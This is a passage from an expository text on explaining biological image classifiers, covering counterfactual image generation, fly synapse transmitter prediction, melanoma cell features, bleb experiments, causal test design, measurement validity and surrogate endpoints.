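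The debris in the malaria comparison is almost certainly an artefact. A simple classifier had separated the two groups of blood smears with 74 per cent accuracy, and it could have used the debris as well as the cells. Lamiable and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method shows both biological differences and artefacts, because researchers can then decide which ones a classifier should use. They also warn that the difference in the number of neurons could come from the mutation or from a bias in how the two cultures grew.

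Generated images can get the size of a difference wrong. In one test, the drug nocodazole scattered the Golgi apparatus, a structure that sorts and packages proteins. Treated and untreated cells differed by 0.40 standard deviations in the real images and by 1.08 in the generated ones. In another test, which followed a protein into the nucleus, the figures were 2.87 and 2.75. Lamiable and colleagues say that real and generated images led to the same conclusion, which is true of the direction of the change but not of its size in the Golgi test. Researchers therefore have to measure the size of a change in real images.

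The transitions don't show a process in living cells either. In transitions where a toxic drug reduced the number of cells, those near the edge of the image slid out of view instead of dying.

### Diffusion models

A generator may combine several differences in one altered image. Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues (2025) try to separate them in *DiffEx* with a diffusion model, which learns to produce images by removing noise step by step. An encoder first summarises each image as a list of numbers, to which DiffEx adds the classifier's score. Further networks then search for directions, or ways of shifting these numbers, that each produce a distinct visible change. DiffEx shifts a sample of images along every direction and selects the directions that change the classifier's output most.

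Bourou and colleagues tested DiffEx on breast cancer cells treated with a high dose of latrunculin B, which is toxic. Two directions removed the cytoplasm, one leaving a single nucleus and the other leaving several. The third moved the nuclei closer together and dimmed the stain for actin, a protein that helps a cell keep its shape. In cells treated with nocodazole, every direction scattered the Golgi apparatus. A rival method that searches for directions using a single image produced no meaningful images of cells. On photographs of faces, it changed several attributes at once, while DiffEx mainly shortened the hair.

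Biologists already knew the effects of both drugs, so these results show that DiffEx can recover a visible difference, but not that it can discover a subtle one. The separation was also incomplete, since the third direction changed both the spacing of the nuclei and the stain. Bourou and colleagues infer from the classifier's accuracy on reconstructed images that the images contain no adversarial artefacts. But the same classifier would accept an altered image with an adversarial pattern, so the inference needs a test that does not depend on that classifier.

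### What an altered image proves

Replacing part of an image is an intervention on the classifier's input, so *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) treats the classifier itself as the causal model. If replacing a patch changes the output, the difference between the two versions caused the change. This supports a model claim about the patch but not yet the model claim about graininess, because the two versions may also differ in brightness, sharpness or some pattern that nobody can see.

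A trained generator can still make needless changes. Suppose half of the cells in each group are small and half are large, and the drug only darkens the nucleus. A generator could darken every nucleus and also make small cells large and large cells small. The results would have the right mixture of sizes, so the discriminator could not detect the error, and translating them back would restore the originals. A mask would help only if the needless change lay outside the patch that matters.

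For the same reason, a counterfactual image does not show how that particular cell would have looked with the drug. Lamiable and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make this claim about single cells because their training data never showed the same cell in both conditions. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* makes a similar point about altered images of tumours. These images can suggest a mechanism, but estimating a treatment's effect requires a defined treatment, the right order of events and control of confounding.

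Several checks narrow down what the patch contains. Researchers can pass an image through the generator without changing its class, which reveals the artefacts that the generator adds. They can also test the altered image on a second classifier with a different design, although some adversarial patterns fool more than one network. After naming the feature, they can edit it by hand, for example by darkening only the nucleus in a real image. If the output changes as predicted, the claim about the model no longer depends on the generator.

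Žigutytė and colleagues tested MoPaDi, a diffusion method that alters images of tumours, by running the altered images through independent classifiers and asking pathologists to describe the changes. In a separate blinded test, experts judged how realistic the images looked. The researchers also separated changes in staining from changes in tissue structure. For a classifier that detects microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair in bowel cancer, structure accounted for most of the change in the prediction. They describe their edits as faithful to the classifier and do not treat them as evidence of biological causes.

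None of these checks establishes that the difference exists in real cells. To establish that, someone has to define the proposed feature and measure it in real images without knowing each image's class. A person who knows the classes and expects treated nuclei to be darker may outline them differently. The blinded measurement is an encoding test and no longer involves the classifier.

### Six transmitters in the fly brain

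Eckstein and colleagues carried out every step on fly synapses, from training a classifier to blinded measurement. A neuron signals by releasing a chemical, the neurotransmitter, from small sacs called vesicles into the cleft, the narrow gap between it and the next cell. Researchers have used electron microscopes to map the connections of entire fly brains, but the images do not directly show which transmitter a neuron uses. Without that information, researchers often cannot tell whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron. Experts can often distinguish the two by eye in larger animals, but not reliably in insects.

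The labels came from 21 earlier studies that had established the transmitters of 356 types of neuron, mostly with antibodies. Neurons of one type have nearly the same shape in every fly, so the researchers could find these types in two existing brain maps, FAFB and HemiBrain. They assumed that a neuron releases the same transmitter at all its synapses, and gave each synapse its neuron's label. FAFB supplied 211,564 labelled synapses, covering six transmitters: acetylcholine, glutamate, GABA, dopamine, serotonin and octopamine.

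A deep network learned to identify the transmitter at each synapse from a 640-nanometre-wide cube of the image around it. On 40,104 synapses from 185 neurons not used in training, its accuracy was 87 per cent. This is the average of its accuracies for the six transmitters, so a program that always answered "acetylcholine" would score only 17 per cent, even though 73 per cent of the labelled synapses use acetylcholine. Assigning each neuron the most common prediction among its synapses raised accuracy to 94 per cent. On HemiBrain, accuracy was 78 per cent per synapse and 91 per cent per neuron.

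As well as whole neurons, the researchers held out brain regions and then hemilineages from training. A hemilineage is a group of roughly 100 neurons that develop together from the same stem cell. Accuracy remained high, so the network was not just recognising a region or a family of neurons. But the hemilineage test was incomplete because its test set contained no serotonin or octopamine neurons.

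Each brain map comes from a single fly, so it counts as one sample for claims about flies in general. Predictions for the two brains agreed for 95 per cent of 2,626 matched neuron types, which is good evidence that the predictions carry over to another fly. But the search for visible features used only FAFB, because its images were sharper, so those features still need to be confirmed in a second fly.

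### From the generator to the ruler

To find the features, Eckstein and colleagues used CycleGANs and a version of the classifier for flat images. This time they required both the original and the translated image to score at least 0.8. For each pair of transmitters, they then inspected the 40 image pairs with the smallest decisive patches.

A difference counted only if it appeared in both directions of translation. For example, translating GABA into acetylcholine brightened the cleft, and the reverse translation darkened it. A generator that brightened the cleft regardless of the target would have failed this test. The test does not exclude an imaging artefact that differs between the classes, because the generator would add it in one direction and remove it in the other.

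This procedure produced at least one visible difference for every pair of transmitters. To check the differences among acetylcholine, GABA and glutamate, people who did not know the predicted transmitter outlined the cleft, the vesicles and the T-bar (a T-shaped structure where vesicles gather) in 222 real synapse images.

| Structure | Difference in real images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Cleft | Brighter for acetylcholine than for GABA or glutamate | At most 0.0001 |
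| Vesicles | Larger for glutamate than for GABA | At most 0.001 |
| T-bar | Darker for glutamate than for acetylcholine | At most 0.001 |

The vesicle result is less certain than its p-value suggests. The test treated 4,264 vesicles as independent once the transmitter was known, but each image contained about 19 vesicles, and vesicles in the same synapse may resemble each other. If their sizes correlated at 0.2, the sample would be equivalent to about 920 independent vesicles. Synapses from the same neuron may also be alike, which affects all three comparisons. A stricter test would take images from neurons not used to train the generator or choose the features, and would compare averages per neuron.

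The three features explain only part of the network's success. A simple classifier given only these measurements reached a balanced accuracy of 0.52 for the three transmitters, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Its test set had only about 44 synapses, so the true figure could plausibly be from 0.37 to 0.67. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that they had not found all the features. Some of the gap may also come from errors in outlining the structures, or from the third dimension, which the original network could use.

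### The classifier's mistakes

Kenyon cells, which help flies learn about smells, release acetylcholine, but the network predicted dopamine for 99.9 per cent of them in both brains. The researchers had left these cells out of the training data because their synapses look unusual and the cells probably release other substances too.

One suspected reason for the errors was contamination, because the image cube around a Kenyon cell synapse can include parts of neighbouring dopamine synapses. Kenyon cells have many dopamine neighbours along their axons (output branches) and few around their dendrites (input branches), so contamination should cause more errors on the axons. But Eckstein and colleagues found that dopamine was the most common prediction for 77 per cent of the axons and 95 per cent of the dendrites. Contamination at test time is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the network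 may still have learned during training to associate Kenyon cell structures with nearby dopamine synapses.

Funke Lab later used QuAC to investigate the same mistake. Its researchers translated Kenyon cell synapses from "dopamine" to "acetylcholine" and examined 100 of the highest-scoring results. They had already seen three of the common changes between correctly classified dopamine and acetylcholine synapses, and concluded that Kenyon cell synapses do resemble the dopamine synapses in the training data. One difference was the length of the cleft, which in flies depends on how many cells receive the signal. Researchers can count those cells in the wiring map and test whether their number explains the resemblance.

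The network's serotonin predictions were the least reliable. It identified only 33 per cent of the known serotonin types in the full brain and 38 per cent in HemiBrain. The FAFB training data contained 4,732 serotonin synapses, but they came from only five neurons. The network also assigned serotonin to about 20 large neurons that release neuropeptides, a different class of signalling molecule. Some of the serotonin neurons in the training data released neuropeptides too, so the network may have learned a sign of neuropeptides instead of serotonin.

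Even a low error rate produces many false predictions for rare transmitters. Earlier studies estimated that the fly brain contains about 130 dopamine neurons, but the network predicted 6,052, not counting Kenyon cells and sensory neurons. Eckstein and colleagues think that many of these neurons release more than one transmitter and that some may be previously unidentified dopamine neurons. But if the network wrongly assigned dopamine to 3 per cent of the brain's roughly 137,000 neurons, that alone would produce about 4,100 false predictions.

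### Does the transmitter shape the synapse?

The swaps support a model claim about the patches. They give weaker support to the claim that the classifier uses cleft brightness, because swapping a patch can change more than the cleft's brightness. Darkening the cleft by hand in real images would test that claim directly.

The blinded measurements do not depend on the classifier or the generator, and they show that cleft brightness, vesicle size and T-bar darkness are associated with the transmitter in this fly. An effect claim would go further and say that using acetylcholine makes the cleft brighter. Nobody assigned the transmitters, however, and a neuron's development could determine both its transmitter and its structure:

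transmitter ← developmental programme → synapse structure

This alternative is worth taking seriously because earlier work on the fly's nerve cord found that each hemilineage uses only one of acetylcholine, glutamate and GABA. Eckstein and colleagues found the same pattern in 88 per cent of 183 hemilineages in the brain, although this result relies on their network's predictions. Holding out hemilineages during training does not rule out the alternative, because different hemilineages can share part of a programme. If one regulatory protein switched on the acetylcholine genes and also produced a brighter cleft, a classifier that used the cleft would succeed on hemilineages left out of its training data.

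The study does not test causal claims, such as whether a brighter cleft changes how strongly a synapse signals, because nobody altered the cleft. The measurement claim holds up better for common transmitters than for rare ones, though Kenyon cells are a clear exception. The score apparently follows the structure of the synapse, which usually indicates the transmitter.

To test the effect claim, researchers could change the transmitter in mature neurons without changing their developmental programme. In a randomly chosen half of the flies, they could disable the genes that neurons use to make and package acetylcholine, and switch on the corresponding genes for GABA. They would then measure the cleft in all the flies without knowing which ones they had altered. If the cleft darkened, the change of transmitter would be the cause, perhaps indirectly, because replacing an excitatory signal with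 an inhibitory one also changes the circuit's activity. If the cleft stayed bright, the developmental programme would be the more likely explanation, although the transmitter might still matter while the synapse is forming.

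## Testing the feature by changing the cells

A feature can remain predictive in new batches, appear in generated images and be confirmed by blinded measurement without affecting anything the cells do later. To test a causal claim, researchers have to change the feature in living cells and record the outcome. A study of melanoma, an aggressive skin cancer, came closer to this test than most but did not carry it out.

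### Predicting which tumours spread

Zaritsky, Jamieson and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable deep learning uncovers cellular properties in label-free live cell images*, tried to use the appearance of a tumour's cells to predict how readily the tumour spreads. Earlier researchers had taken tumours from melanoma patients and grown them in mice with weakened immune systems. All the tumours spread in the mice, some to many organs and others mainly to the lungs. Those that spread widely came from patients who had died, and the others came from patients whom treatment had cured. Zaritsky and colleagues had seven tumours whose pattern of spread was known, three of which had spread widely.

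The researchers photographed unstained living cells on a thick slab of collagen, a fibrous protein found in skin, every minute for at least two hours. They also filmed other melanoma cells and healthy pigment cells, for a total of more than 12,000 cells and about 1.7 million images. Many of the cells were round and covered in moving blisters, whether or not their tumour spread widely.

The researchers then trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and redraw the image from that list. Theirs reduced each 65,536-pixel image to 56 numbers, called latent features. This training used no information about which tumours spread. A linear classifier, a much simpler program, then used that information to find the weighted sum of the 56 features that best separated the two groups.

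The researchers trained the classifier on six of the tumours and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each tumour. The AUC for single cells was only 0.71, but classifying each tumour by the share of its cells labelled as poor spreaders put all seven in the correct group. The chance of guessing all seven correctly is 1 in 128. A rank test comparing three tumours with four is stricter, because even perfect separation gives a two-sided p-value of 2/35, or 0.057.

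Batch effects were a real danger. The researchers filmed four of the tumours side by side on several days. For three of the four, images of the same tumour on different days were not clearly more alike than images of different tumours on the same day. When the researchers also left out everything filmed on the same day as the test images, the classifier was right for 32 of 49 combinations of tumour and day. That is better than chance but much weaker than seven out of seven.

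### Exaggerating one feature

Zaritsky and colleagues next checked how strongly each of the 56 features correlated with the classifier's score. Feature 56 stood out in all seven tumours, and low values went with a prediction of wide spread. Its values also differed between the two groups of tumours, so it was not merely a suppressor. But when the researchers sorted real cells by feature 56, they could see no pattern.

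They therefore used the autoencoder to draw cells that did not exist. They took the 56 numbers for a real cell, changed only the last one, and had the network draw the result:

image(t) = decoder(z₁, …, z₅₅, z₅₆ + t)

Like a counterfactual image, this removes the natural variation between cells. It also lets researchers exaggerate a feature. The researchers varied feature 56 from 3.5 standard deviations below its average to 3.5 above. If its values are normally distributed, only about 1 real cell in 2,000 lies outside that range. As the feature approached the values that predicted wide spread, the cells grew pseudopodial extensions, temporary projections of the kind that many cells use to crawl. The cells also became brighter at the edges and inside, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the cells scatter more light.

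Exaggerating the feature can produce unrealistic cell images, because the network was trained on few or no real cells at the extremes. In a separate comparison of patients' cells with long-established cell lines, the cell in one exaggerated image appeared in pieces.

The researchers also trained a second autoencoder on the same images, and this time the information was spread over several features. When they shifted all the features at once, each in proportion to its weight in the classifier, they saw the same two changes, in the extensions and the brightness. The result therefore doesn't depend on having a single decisive feature, and the changes are unlikely to be quirks of one network. But shifting features by their weights can also move suppressors, and an artefact in the shared images could distort the results from both networks.

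### A test in mice

The researchers applied their classifiers to six melanoma cell lines that laboratories had grown for years. All seven classifiers ranked the A375 line as the best at spreading and MV3 as the worst. This prediction was surprising because MV3 came from a lymph node that cancer had already reached and had a reputation for spreading, while A375 came from a primary tumour.

Five mice per cell line each received 100 cells, injected under the skin. Tumours visible to the naked eye appeared in organs other than the lungs in all five mice given A375 cells, but in only one of the five given MV3 cells. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.048 for that difference.

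However, the A375 cells had more time to spread. The MV3 tumours grew faster, so the researchers ended that part of the experiment after 24 days, compared with 35 for A375. They assume the size of the main tumour limits spread more than time does. Examining some of the A375 mice on day 24 would have tested this.

The experiment's evidence that the classifier can rank cell lines is a single comparison of two lines, which a random guess would have ordered correctly half the time. A separate study adds a little support because it found that A375 spreads more aggressively than SK-MEL-2, another of the six lines, as the classifier had predicted.

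The mouse test supports the prediction but not the claim that extensions or light scattering cause cancer to spread. A375 and MV3 differ in their mutations, their growth rate and much else, and any of these differences could affect both the look of the cells and their spread:

appearance ← other differences between the lines → spread

The mice would have given the same result if the extensions and the scattering were harmless by-products.

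### Cells that changed by themselves

The other validation used cells whose score changed during filming. One cell became brighter as its score went from low to high in less than ten minutes. Comparing a cell with itself keeps its genes and most of its history constant, so this is good evidence that feature 56 is related to brightness in real cells as well as generated ones.

The researchers could not confirm the extensions in this way, and the evidence for them comes only from generated images. *Surveying the metastatic single cell state* (Nevarez, 2022), a thesis that reprints the study, nevertheless describes both properties as hallmarks of metastatic cells (cells that spread).

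These transitions also don't show that a cell became better at spreading when its score rose. The labels describe what whole tumours did in mice over a much longer time, and nobody tested what the cell would do next. A score that can change so much in ten minutes may reflect a passing state that cells from widely spreading tumours enter more often. The laboratory could sort living cells into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and inject each group into different mice. This would test whether the score predicts anything about individual cells, but not what causes the spread.

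In a dish, cells from the widely spreading tumours did not move more than the others, even though the extensions help many cells to crawl and so could plausibly help tumours to spread. Zaritsky and colleagues hypothesise instead that the extensions may strengthen signals that help cells to grow and survive.

*Quantitative cell imaging approaches to metastatic state profiling* (Nevarez and Hao, 2022) describes a comparison that holds more of the background constant. Other researchers grew 14 colonies from one breast cancer cell line, each from a single cell. The colonies kept distinct shapes, which fell into seven types. When the researchers implanted them in mice, colonies with the same shape behaved similarly. But the colonies could also differ in their genes and gene activity, and the researchers did not change shape directly. The results also conflicted with an earlier bone cancer study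 on whether elongated cells spread more.

### Changing the input of a network that predicts cell fate

In *Virtual Perturbations to Assess Explainability of Deep-Learning Based Cell Fate Predictors*, Soelistyo, Charras and Lowe (2023) changed a network's data rather than cells. They studied cell competition, in which one kind of cell in a tissue eliminates another. *Learning the rules of cell competition without prior scientific knowledge* (2021) describes the two competitors, normal kidney cells and kidney cells with too little of a protein called Scribble. The cells with too little Scribble usually lose.

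The network predicted the fate of a losing cell. Soelistyo and colleagues altered the network's inputs, or the numbers it computed from them, and recorded how the prediction changed. Changing a cell's surroundings changed its predicted fate. They describe this method as a way to discover causal relationships in the network's output "and by extension, in the underlying phenomenon itself".

The claim that crowding causes cells to die needs further evidence, because crowding could instead be a symptom of dying. If cells shrink hours before they die and their neighbours move into the space, deleting the neighbours from the image could lower the predicted risk, but removing the real neighbours would not save the cell.

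Other evidence came from earlier time-lapse experiments, which had found that local density strongly affects how often such cells divide and die, and that the two competitors differ in their sensitivity to it. *Cell-scale biophysical determinants of cell competition in epithelia* (Gradeci, Bove and colleagues, 2021) had used time-lapse data to build a simulation of how the behaviour of single cells determines which kind wins. It distinguishes competition through mechanical stress in the tissue from competition through chemical signals between nearby cells. Soelistyo and colleagues were studying the mechanical kind, in which a biologist would expect the surroundings to have an effect.

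They compared the network's answers with these known properties and concluded that it had captured them. This shows that altering the inputs can recover a known answer. When the method gives a new answer, there is nothing to compare it with, so someone has to test it by changing the real tissue. To test crowding, a laboratory could grow the cells on a stretched sheet of rubber and then let the sheet shrink. The review *Single-cell and spatial multi-omics for studying cell competition in the tumor microenvironment* gives networks trained on gene activity a similarly limited role. It recommends using them to nominate genetic programmes that may differ between winners and losers, but does not treat them as detectors of competition.

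### Removing and adding blebs

In a 2023 *Nature* study, Andrew Weems, Gaudenz Danuser and colleagues changed the blebs on living cells. Blebs are round blisters that swell out of a cell's membrane and usually shrink back within minutes. They had covered many of the cells in the melanoma study, of which Danuser was also a senior author.

Healthy cells that detach from their tissue die unless they reattach within hours, a process called anoikis. UT Southwestern's *Cell membrane 'blebs' could hold new targets for anti-cancer drugs* (2023) explains that detached healthy cells can form blebs for only about an hour, while detached melanoma cells form them indefinitely and stay alive. Taken alone, this is a correlation between blebbing and survival, and cancer cells differ from healthy ones in many other ways.

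When the researchers blocked blebbing in three kinds of melanoma cell, detached cells became more vulnerable to death, according to UT Southwestern's *Gone without Blebs* (2023). *Anoikis resistance and cancer* describes the two methods they used. They applied wheat germ agglutinin, a plant protein that sticks to sugars on the cell's surface, or enclosed the cell in a gel "coffin" that physically blocked blebs. Either method could have harmed the cells in some other way, but the two methods are unlikely to have done so in the same way. The effect was weaker in A375 cells, which still resisted anoikis without blebs unless they also received a cancer drug.

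The researchers also tested the opposite change by introducing mutations that made healthy cells bleb for longer. These cells became as resistant to anoikis as cancer cells, and blocking their blebs increased death again. Blebs therefore mattered for survival both in cells that already had them and in cells that had gained them.

Further experiments examined how blebs keep cells alive. The proposed chain is

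blebs → curved membrane → septins → NRAS signals → survival

Septins are proteins that gather where a membrane is strongly curved. There they hold NRAS, a protein that can send survival signals, together with the proteins it acts on. The researchers blocked septins with the chemical forchlorfenuron and with a defective septin that interferes with the normal ones. UT Southwestern reports that this did not change the shape of the blebs, but the cells lost their resistance to anoikis. Blebs did not protect the cells without working septins, which counts against the idea that they protect cells purely mechanically, such as by relieving pressure.

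Survival signals can also affect blebs. ERK is a protein further along the same survival pathway, and *Erk regulation of actin capping and bundling by Eps8 promotes cortex tension* reports that blocking it can stop confined cancer cells from forming large blebs. *CD44 restricts EGFR mobility to polarize cytoskeletal signalling modules driving bleb-based migration* likewise describes ERK as driving bleb-based movement in confined melanoma cells. If Weems and colleagues had removed blebs only with an ERK blocker, the cells' death would have been ambiguous, because the drug interferes with survival signals directly. The gel coffin is less open to that objection.

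These experiments support a causal claim about the survival of detached cells in a laboratory, but not necessarily one about spread in a patient. *Proteolysis free amoeboid migration of melanoma cells* shows that melanoma cells also use blebs to wear tunnels through dense collagen. If blocking blebs reduced the number of new tumours in a mouse, the cause could be poorer survival, poorer movement or both. *Amoeboid cancer cells at a glance* notes that researchers have demonstrated the septin mechanism in melanoma, embryonic mouse cells and Merkel cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, but do not know how many other cell types use it.

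Weems and colleagues tested A375, MV3 and a patient's cells labelled M498, the same label as one of the poorly spreading tumours in the earlier study. Blebs helped all three kinds of cell survive. In the earlier films, cells from both groups of tumours had blebs, so the mere presence of blebs could not help a classifier separate the groups. Researchers who start from the classifier's features can therefore miss a cause that all the cells share.

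### A drug with two separate effects

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether the extensions in the generated melanoma images help cells to survive. It finds a drug that prevents extensions and tries four doses, each on many separate cultures:

| Dose | Cells with extensions | Cells alive after two days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 1 | 60% | 65% |
| 2 | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | 10% | 40% |

Survival falls by half a percentage point for every point lost in extensions. This looks like a convincing dose-response, but two causal graphs can produce it:

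drug → extensions → survival

extensions ← drug → survival

In the graph with two separate routes, the drug might also poison the cell's energy supply, while the extensions have no effect on survival. The drug's effects on the extensions and the energy supply both grow with the dose, so changing the dose would not separate them. Washing the drug out would not separate them either, because the extensions and the energy supply could both recover.

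The laboratory needs to remove the extensions without the drug. It could switch off a gene that cells need to form extensions and that the drug does not affect, so that only 10 per cent of the cells have them. It would then give the highest dose to half of these cultures. The two graphs predict different survival rates:

| Cells | If extensions cause survival | If the drug has separate effects |
|---|---|---|
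| Untreated | 80% | 80% |
| Drug only | 40% | 40% |
| Gene off only | 40% | 80% |
| Gene off and drug | 40% | 40% |

If 80 per cent of the cells survive in cultures with the gene off and no drug, the loss of extensions did not kill the cells in the original experiment.

The missing extensions may account for only part of the drug's effect. If switching off only the gene lowers survival by 10 percentage points, to 70 per cent, then the missing extensions account for a quarter of the drug's 40-point effect, and the drug's other effect accounts for the remaining 30 points. This assumes that the two losses add together and that switching off the gene does no other harm. If the gene also helps cells take in nutrients, some or all of the 10 points may come from reduced nutrient uptake.

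Another experiment could restore the extensions with the drug still present, for example by switching on a protein that produces them through a route the drug does not block. If survival stays at 40 per cent, extensions are not enough to save the cells. If it rises to 80 per cent, the case that extensions help cells survive becomes much stronger.

### Designing the decisive test

The same reasoning applies to the brightness that Zaritsky and colleagues found, but that feature needs a clearer definition before anyone can change it. They suggest that the scattered light may come from lysosomes, the compartments where a cell breaks down waste, or from dense droplets inside the cell. Adding lysosomes could brighten a cell as much as adding droplets but have the opposite effect on its spread. A laboratory would have to choose one and measure it directly.

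A study should then change that structure by at least two unrelated methods, with different side effects as well as different equipment. Researchers can produce blebs by sucking on the membrane with a fine pipette or by changing the salt concentration around the cell, as *Cell Blebbing upon Addition of Cryoprotectants* describes. But both methods put the membrane under mechanical stress, so they could share a side effect unrelated to blebs.

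Interventions on the cell's internal skeleton are especially likely to change more than intended. Nevarez and Hao describe an experiment on breast cancer cells that could take four different shapes. The researchers disturbed Rho/ROCK, a signalling pathway that controls how cells contract. This changed how the cells moved between shapes rather than fixing them in one. Activating the pathway made blebbing more common, but it also increased shape changes overall, which a laboratory measuring only blebs would have missed.

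The autoencoder could help with this check. After an intervention meant to change only the extensions, the laboratory could film the cells and compute all 56 features. If 20 of the others had also shifted, the intervention would have changed more of the cell's appearance than planned. Treated and untreated cells would have to be filmed on the same days, since the features also vary with batch. The check covers only what an unstained image can show, so the laboratory would still need to measure properties such as growth rate and energy supply.

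A dose-response experiment is more useful when the laboratory plots survival against the measured feature instead of the dose. If extensions alone determine survival, the points for two drugs should fall on the same curve. In the example above, the first drug left 30 per cent of cells with extensions and 50 per cent alive. If another drug also leaves 30 per cent with extensions but 75 per cent alive, at least one drug affects survival in some other way.

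Survival may not fall in proportion to the reduction in blebbing. *Surface-guided computing to analyze subcellular morphology and membrane-associated signals in 3D* describes evidence that stable septin structures form after several pulses of septin in quick succession, and proposes that repeated blebbing pushes the local amount of septin over a threshold. If so, a small reduction in blebbing might not affect survival, while a larger one could kill many cells. A laboratory that tested only one weak dose might wrongly conclude that blebs don't affect survival.

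Reversing the change helps rule out permanent damage and slow drift in the culture as explanations. *Microtubule-Mediated Inositol Lipid Signaling Plays Critical Roles in Regulation of Blebbing* reports an unusually clean reversal in single-celled amoebae. When the researchers pressed a microneedle through the middle of a cell, the half without the nucleus began to bleb. When they removed the needle, the halves rejoined and the blebbing stopped, and they could repeat this in the same cell. But the needle also separates that half from the nucleus, so a change in survival could come from the separation instead of the blebs.

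Geneticists call this kind of reversal a rescue. They disable a gene, see the cells change, and then put a working copy back. If the cells recover, the missing gene caused the change, not accidental damage from the editing. But a gene, like a drug, may affect the extensions and survival separately, so a successful rescue supports a causal claim about the gene but not yet about the extensions.

Comparing cells that differ in only one gene avoids most of the differences between lines such as A375 and MV3. But laboratories often grow an edited line from a single cell, which can itself change how the cells look. Zaritsky and colleagues compared six melanoma lines with four colonies grown from single cells of such lines, without editing any genes. Their classifier put all ten in the correct category. A single edited colony could therefore differ from its parent line even if the edit had no effect.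 The laboratory needs several edited colonies and several unedited ones grown in the same way.

For the melanoma feature, the final step would be to implant altered or unaltered cells from several patients' tumours into randomly assigned mice, and have someone who does not know which group each mouse is in look for new tumours. Five mice per group would be enough to detect only a very large effect. If all five control mice developed distant tumours and only two of the five mice with altered cells did, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.17, compared with 0.01 for the same proportions with ten mice per group. The laboratory would also have to compare the groups after the same number of days and record the size of the main tumours, because an intervention that slows growth could reduce spread even if the extensions do not contribute to it.

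## When a score can stand in for a property or an outcome

The laboratory in the plate experiment may only want a readout of mitochondrial damage, rather than to know whether graininess kills cells. With a readout, it could test thousands of drugs without examining the mitochondria each time. Using a score this way requires a measurement claim. Psychologists have long argued about what makes such claims true, because they measure things they cannot see, such as intelligence.

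### What makes a measurement valid

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test's results. Mitochondrial damage exists, so the classifier's score is a valid measure of it if the score would change when someone damaged or repaired the mitochondria and changed nothing else.

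An older view, which goes back to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, starts from a theory that connects the attribute to other things. On this view, a test is valid to the extent that its scores correlate with those things as the theory predicts. Cells with damaged mitochondria should have less energy, grow more slowly and die sooner, so a score for mitochondrial damage gains support if it correlates with all of these. For Borsboom and colleagues, such correlations can be evidence of validity but do not constitute it.

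The two views can disagree about the same score. Suppose a disease damages mitochondria and also shrinks cells. Severity has a variance of 1, and damage and shrinkage each equal severity plus independent noise with a variance of 1. One classifier uses only shrinkage. Another detects the damage itself, but with additional noise of variance 6. Both scores correlate with damage at 0.5. If a drug repaired the mitochondria without changing cell size, only the second score would fall, so only the second classifier measures damage. A wider set of correlations would also reveal the difference, but only if someone thought to measure shrinkage, which correlates perfectly with the first score and at 0.25 with the second.

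The causal definition sets no minimum for how much the attribute must affect the score. A score that responds slightly to damage and strongly to the microscope's lamp is still valid under this definition, so researchers also need to know how precise a valid score is.

The requirement that the attribute exists is harder to meet when researchers train a classifier to separate patients' cells from healthy ones and call its output a score for "diseased-looking" cells. The disease may damage mitochondria in some patients and block the removal of waste in others, in which case no single attribute produces the score. Researchers could define "diseased-looking" as whatever the score responds to, but then the score would be valid whatever it detected. *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2003) shows that validity depends heavily on the meaning of "measures", which differs between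 theories of measurement. In classical test theory, for example, a true score is the average result over imagined repetitions of the same test, so a classifier that reliably detected the lamp would have a true score.

### From measuring damage to choosing a drug

A score can be a valid measure of mitochondrial damage in untreated cells and still lead a laboratory to choose the wrong drug. Suppose that 10 of 5,000 compounds repair mitochondria, and that 50 others lower the score just as much only by changing how the cells take up a stain. Five out of six compounds that lower the score this much then do nothing for the mitochondria. Even a drug that repairs mitochondria may not keep the cells alive, because the damage may be a by-product of whatever kills them, or the drug may be toxic in some other way.

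Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate outcomes, which are measurements that a trial uses in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Blood pressure, for instance, responds to a drug within weeks, while a difference in deaths may take years to appear. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict criterion: testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate must be a valid way to test whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually check this through a related condition:

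P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

In words, once someone knows a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome.

Suppose that 5 per cent of patients with a normal blood marker and 20 per cent of those with an abnormal one die within a year. A drug raises the share of patients with a normal marker from 40 to 80 per cent. If the condition holds, the death rate falls from 14 to 8 per cent. If the drug also adds 8 percentage points to every patient's risk, the death rate rises to 16 per cent, even though the marker improves by the same amount.

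The criterion's main weakness is that researchers can check it only by counting deaths among people who take the drug, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. They also have to show that the drug has no remaining effect on deaths once they account for the surrogate, and a small trial can easily miss such an effect. A surrogate that meets the criterion for one drug may not meet it for another that works differently.

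Molenberghs (2002) adds that the condition matches Prentice's definition only when the surrogate and the outcome each have two possible values. Suppose a marker can be low, normal or high, with low and high values equally dangerous. A drug that moves patients from low to high changes the marker but not the number of deaths, even though the condition holds.

Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, questions whether meeting the criterion is enough. A surrogate can meet the condition by coincidence without having any effect on the outcome:

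marker = general health + drug effect

survival time = general health + drug effect

Suppose a drug raises a marker and separately improves survival by exactly as much. The marker then predicts survival perfectly, with or without the drug. A second drug that raised only the marker would look just as effective judged by the marker, but it wouldn't improve survival.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

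After a heart attack, many patients have premature heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes these beats as a risk factor for death that doctors often treated with drugs. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the beats saves lives.

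The researchers first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats, choosing from encainide, flecainide and moricizine. By March 1989 they had found one for about three quarters of 2,309 patients. They then randomly assigned these patients to either the drug that had suppressed their extra beats or a placebo. Every patient who received a drug in the main trial had therefore already responded to it, as judged by the surrogate.

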